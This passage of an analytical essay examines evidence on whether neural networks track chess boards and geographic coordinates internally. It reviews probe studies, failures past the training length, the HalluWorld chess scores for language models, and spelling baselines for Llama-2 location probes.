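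The results for the Lichess network trained on all legal moves look the most contradictory. Its moves are legal 99.98% of the time, so we would expect it to break a rule in fewer than one ordinary game in a hundred, yet it failed in 91% of games against random moves. The main reason is probably that these games were long. No training game had more than 150 moves, counting both players. This network's games against random moves averaged 132 moves after the opening, and Balogh and Jelasity found that such networks become extremely unreliable once a game passes the longest training length.

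They infer that the networks have no abstract representation of the board that is independent of input length. But networks of this design (GPT-2) add a learned vector for each place in the input, and the vectors for places beyond the training length were never trained. Those untrained vectors could make a network fail on longer inputs even if it had tracked the board perfectly up to the training length. Another 24 networks with the LLaMA design, which marks places differently, also failed often, but they too were tested on lengths they had never been trained on.

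A separate count of illegal moves and wrong endings suggests how many failures came earlier. For the network trained on all legal moves in 10 million random games, these two kinds of failure account for 12% of games against random moves, compared with a total of 87%. The gap is largest where games lasted longest, so the count probably leaves out failures beyond the training length. Against the first version of the look-ahead opponent, the same count gives 84% of games. The length limit therefore explains most failures against random moves, but not most failures against the strongest opponent.

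Unfamiliar openings also made the networks less reliable. Balogh and Jelasity began games with random legal moves absent from the training games. For the Lichess network that predicts the next move, failures against the first look-ahead version rose from about 39% to 67% after 20 random opening moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Against an opponent that moved at random, failures rose from 11% to 49.5% after 60 random opening moves. The network had seemed more reliable partly because its games stayed close to human play.

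A network can make an illegal move even when it represents the board correctly. Trying to move from an empty square, or to move an opponent's piece, suggests that its board is wrong. More often, the network tried to move a piece of its own that had no legal move, or broke a rule such as the one against putting a king next to the other king. Networks trained on random games, or on all legal moves, made most of these rule errors with the king. Whether a king move is legal depends on every square the opponent attacks, so a network could represent the board correctly and still make an illegal king move, much as the taxi model could represent the right intersection and still fail later on the route.

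### Is the probe's board separate from the predicted moves?

Balogh and Jelasity argue that the board has no causal role, or only a limited one, in most of these networks. Their clearest evidence comes from training the probe and the network together. On 10 million random games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to 100.0% but didn't make the network's moves more reliable. The first look-ahead opponent still made the network fail in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without the joint probe.

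They also examined the illegal moves that networks made against the opponent that tried to confuse the probe. For networks trained on the three largest sets of games, at least 80% of these moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read. (The paper defines this measure in two opposite ways, and this figure uses the one that fits its conclusion.) So the network usually predicted an illegal move even though its activations contained enough information to reject it. This could mean that the network doesn't use the board, or that it makes mistakes in working out the legal moves from it.

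A weaker argument is that confusing the probe seldom caused illegal moves. The ordinary next-move network trained on 10 million random games failed in 54% of games against the probe-confusing opponent and 67% against random moves. But the games against random moves were also longer, averaging 107 moves rather than 44. In a separate count of illegal moves and wrong endings, the rate was 52% against the probe-confusing opponent and 26% against random moves. Most of the extra failures were wrong endings, but illegal moves also rose, from 9% against random moves to 13%. Positions that confuse the probe therefore seem to be harder for the network too, though this doesn't show that one error causes the other.

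Balogh and Jelasity base their last argument on gradients. They calculated the direction in which changing the vector *x* after the final layer most increases the probe's loss, and did the same for the move predictor's loss. The average cosine was between 0 and 0.034, so the two directions were almost at right angles. They conclude that the probe and the predictor rely on independent parts of the vector.

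Unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles in a space this large. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation

1 / √*d* = 1 / √768 ≈ 0.036

The measured values are therefore about as small as we would expect from two unrelated directions. If the directions were random, though, an average over 10,000 games should be much closer to zero than 0.034, so in some networks they are weakly related. The average could also hide stronger relations, since positive and negative cosines cancel out.

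A bigger problem is that even zero overlap would not show that the network does not use the board. It could have used the board in earlier layers and then written the legal moves in other directions. Othello-GPT seems to work this way, since its board remains readable after the last layer but edits to it work only in the middle layers.

Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. Their results show that the board represented there has little direct influence on the predicted move, but their method can't detect whether the network used the board earlier. Testing that would require editing the middle layers of the same networks. Davis and colleagues' successful edits make it likely that some chess networks do use the board, although the network they edited was trained on different data.

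The chess probe scores also need careful interpretation. Balogh and Jelasity used black and white labels, which linear probes predict poorly in Othello, but their accuracies were comparable to those Karvonen got with relative labels. These absolute labels may suit chess better because pieces never change colour and the two players' pawns move in opposite directions. At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, which inflates overall accuracy. Without joint training, the probe for the ordinary Lichess network scored 97.0% on all squares, but 91.8% when correctly identified empty squares were excluded. Its accuracy on pieces fell as games went on.

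### Training a network to output the board

Instead of using probes, Walker and Lyons trained networks to report the position directly, using 10 million human games from Lichess. After each move, the networks had to output the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it was, the remaining castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. Walker and Lyons counted a position as exact only if all 75 outputs were right.

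Small transformers did much worse than small recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every move instead of looking back over the whole list of moves. In human games, a one-layer transformer got 26.7% of positions exactly right, while the best of three recurrent designs got 52.0%. With two layers, the transformer reached 74.4% and the recurrent networks 96.6% to 99.1%. At the largest size, about 35 to 43 million parameters, the difference almost disappeared.

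| Test games | Exact positions | Games exact throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 99.95–99.99% | 98.97–99.76% |
| Random legal games, cut to the same lengths | 96.60–99.03% | – |
| Random legal games, full length | 61.19–81.13% | 4.36–10.83% |

*Range across the four designs at their largest size.*

Every move in the random test also occurred in the training games, so unfamiliar tokens can't explain the lower scores. The second row shows that unfamiliar positions lower scores by up to about three percentage points when the games are no longer than human ones. This drop could mean that the networks had partly learned what human positions usually look like. But they had never trained on random games, so it could also mean that they had learned the rules of movement less accurately for rare situations.

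The drop in the last row is much larger mainly because random games are longer, averaging 328 moves against 69 for human games. It is also hard to tell how much of the board the networks got wrong. A wrong move counter makes a position inexact even if every piece is in the right place, and long random games reach move numbers that human games rarely do. The published averages imply that an inexact position had, on average, only between one and two wrong outputs out of 75, which could be counters or misplaced pieces.

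These networks received the correct board as a training target after every move, so their scores show what such designs can learn with that help. They don't show what a network learns from predicting moves alone.

### Can general language models follow a game?

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on seven kinds of chess question. Two kinds provided a list of moves but no board. One asked how many of a player's pieces the opponent had captured over 25 to 88 moves. The other asked for a legal move after more than 40 moves, in a position with few legal moves.

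| Model | Wrong number of captures | Illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without thinking | 29.2% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5, without thinking | 85.4% | 26.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 90.0% |

*Error rates for selected models. "Thinking" means that the model generates intermediate reasoning before it answers.*

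With thinking, GPT-5.5 made no errors on either task, though with about 50 questions per task its true error rate could be as high as 6%. The improvement from thinking is large, but it does not show that the model's activations track the board from move to move, because a model that writes intermediate text can reconstruct the position step by step in that text and read it back. Othello-GPT cannot do this.

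Both tasks also allow shortcuts. In the capture task, the move list marks every capture with an "x", as in "Bxc5", so a model could answer correctly by counting the marks on one player's moves, without knowing where any piece stands. It could also fail because it counts badly, which may be why GPT-5.5 without thinking did so much worse on this task than on the other.

The published example of the legal-move task ends with White's king moving to d2 and Black's rook moving to e4. White now has five legal moves, all with the king. A model that knew only these last two moves could work out that the king must stay off the e-file, which the rook attacks, and choose any other adjacent square. All five of those squares are legal, so the model could find a correct answer without the earlier moves, which are needed only to check it. The task could detect board tracking more reliably if it required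 a list of every legal move, or used pairs of games with the same last few moves but different legal replies.

### Place names and coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, made a similar claim about geography. They gave place names to Meta's Llama-2 language models and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates from the activations at the end of its name. The probes' high scores for places around the world attracted attention because nobody had trained the models on a map as such.

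A place name can reveal where the place is, just as a list of moves can reveal part of the board. Its spelling often reflects the local language, and some names in this dataset include a state or a New York borough. Garg therefore set a baseline for the original probes by training predictors on the same training places, using only the sequences of two to four characters in each name.

| Places | Spelling floor | Probe, Llama-2 7B | Probe, Llama-2 70B |
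|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

*Share of the variation in coordinates that each predictor explains (R²). The two models have about 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.*

Spelling explains a surprisingly large part of the world score, but the probes do much better. They close 70% and 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score of 1 for world places, and 63% and 75% for places in the United States. The highest achievable score is unknown and may be below 1, because a name alone may not identify a place. If it is below 1, the probes close more of the gap than these percentages show. A better predictor from spelling would lower the percentages.

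For New York, by contrast, the larger model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's 0.22 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a spatial model of the city, since the largest model did best. Garg points out that larger models may instead make better use of borough names and numbers in the text. When the original study trained probes without one borough and tested them on it, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

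The scores support the claim that Llama-2's activations contain information about where places are in the world and in the United States, beyond what these spelling predictors can learn. They don't show that the activations contain a map of New York, but they don't rule it out. A conditional probe, which receives both the spelling and the activations, would test this more directly.

Even the world result doesn't show that the model has a map in which the distances between places matter. The model could have learned that Kyoto is in Japan and Lyon is in France, and the probe could have learned roughly where each country is. With little information about where towns lie within countries, the probe would probably still score high across the world, because most of the variation is between distant countries. Giving the floor's predictor each place's country would control for this knowledge, which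 the spelling floor doesn't do. To beat that new floor, the probe would have to locate places within countries.

In Othello, a network can beat the placement floor by computing flips, but no rule derives a place's coordinates from its name, so Llama-2 has to use facts it learned from its training text. A high score for Llama-2 is therefore evidence of stored knowledge, not of tracking a changing state.
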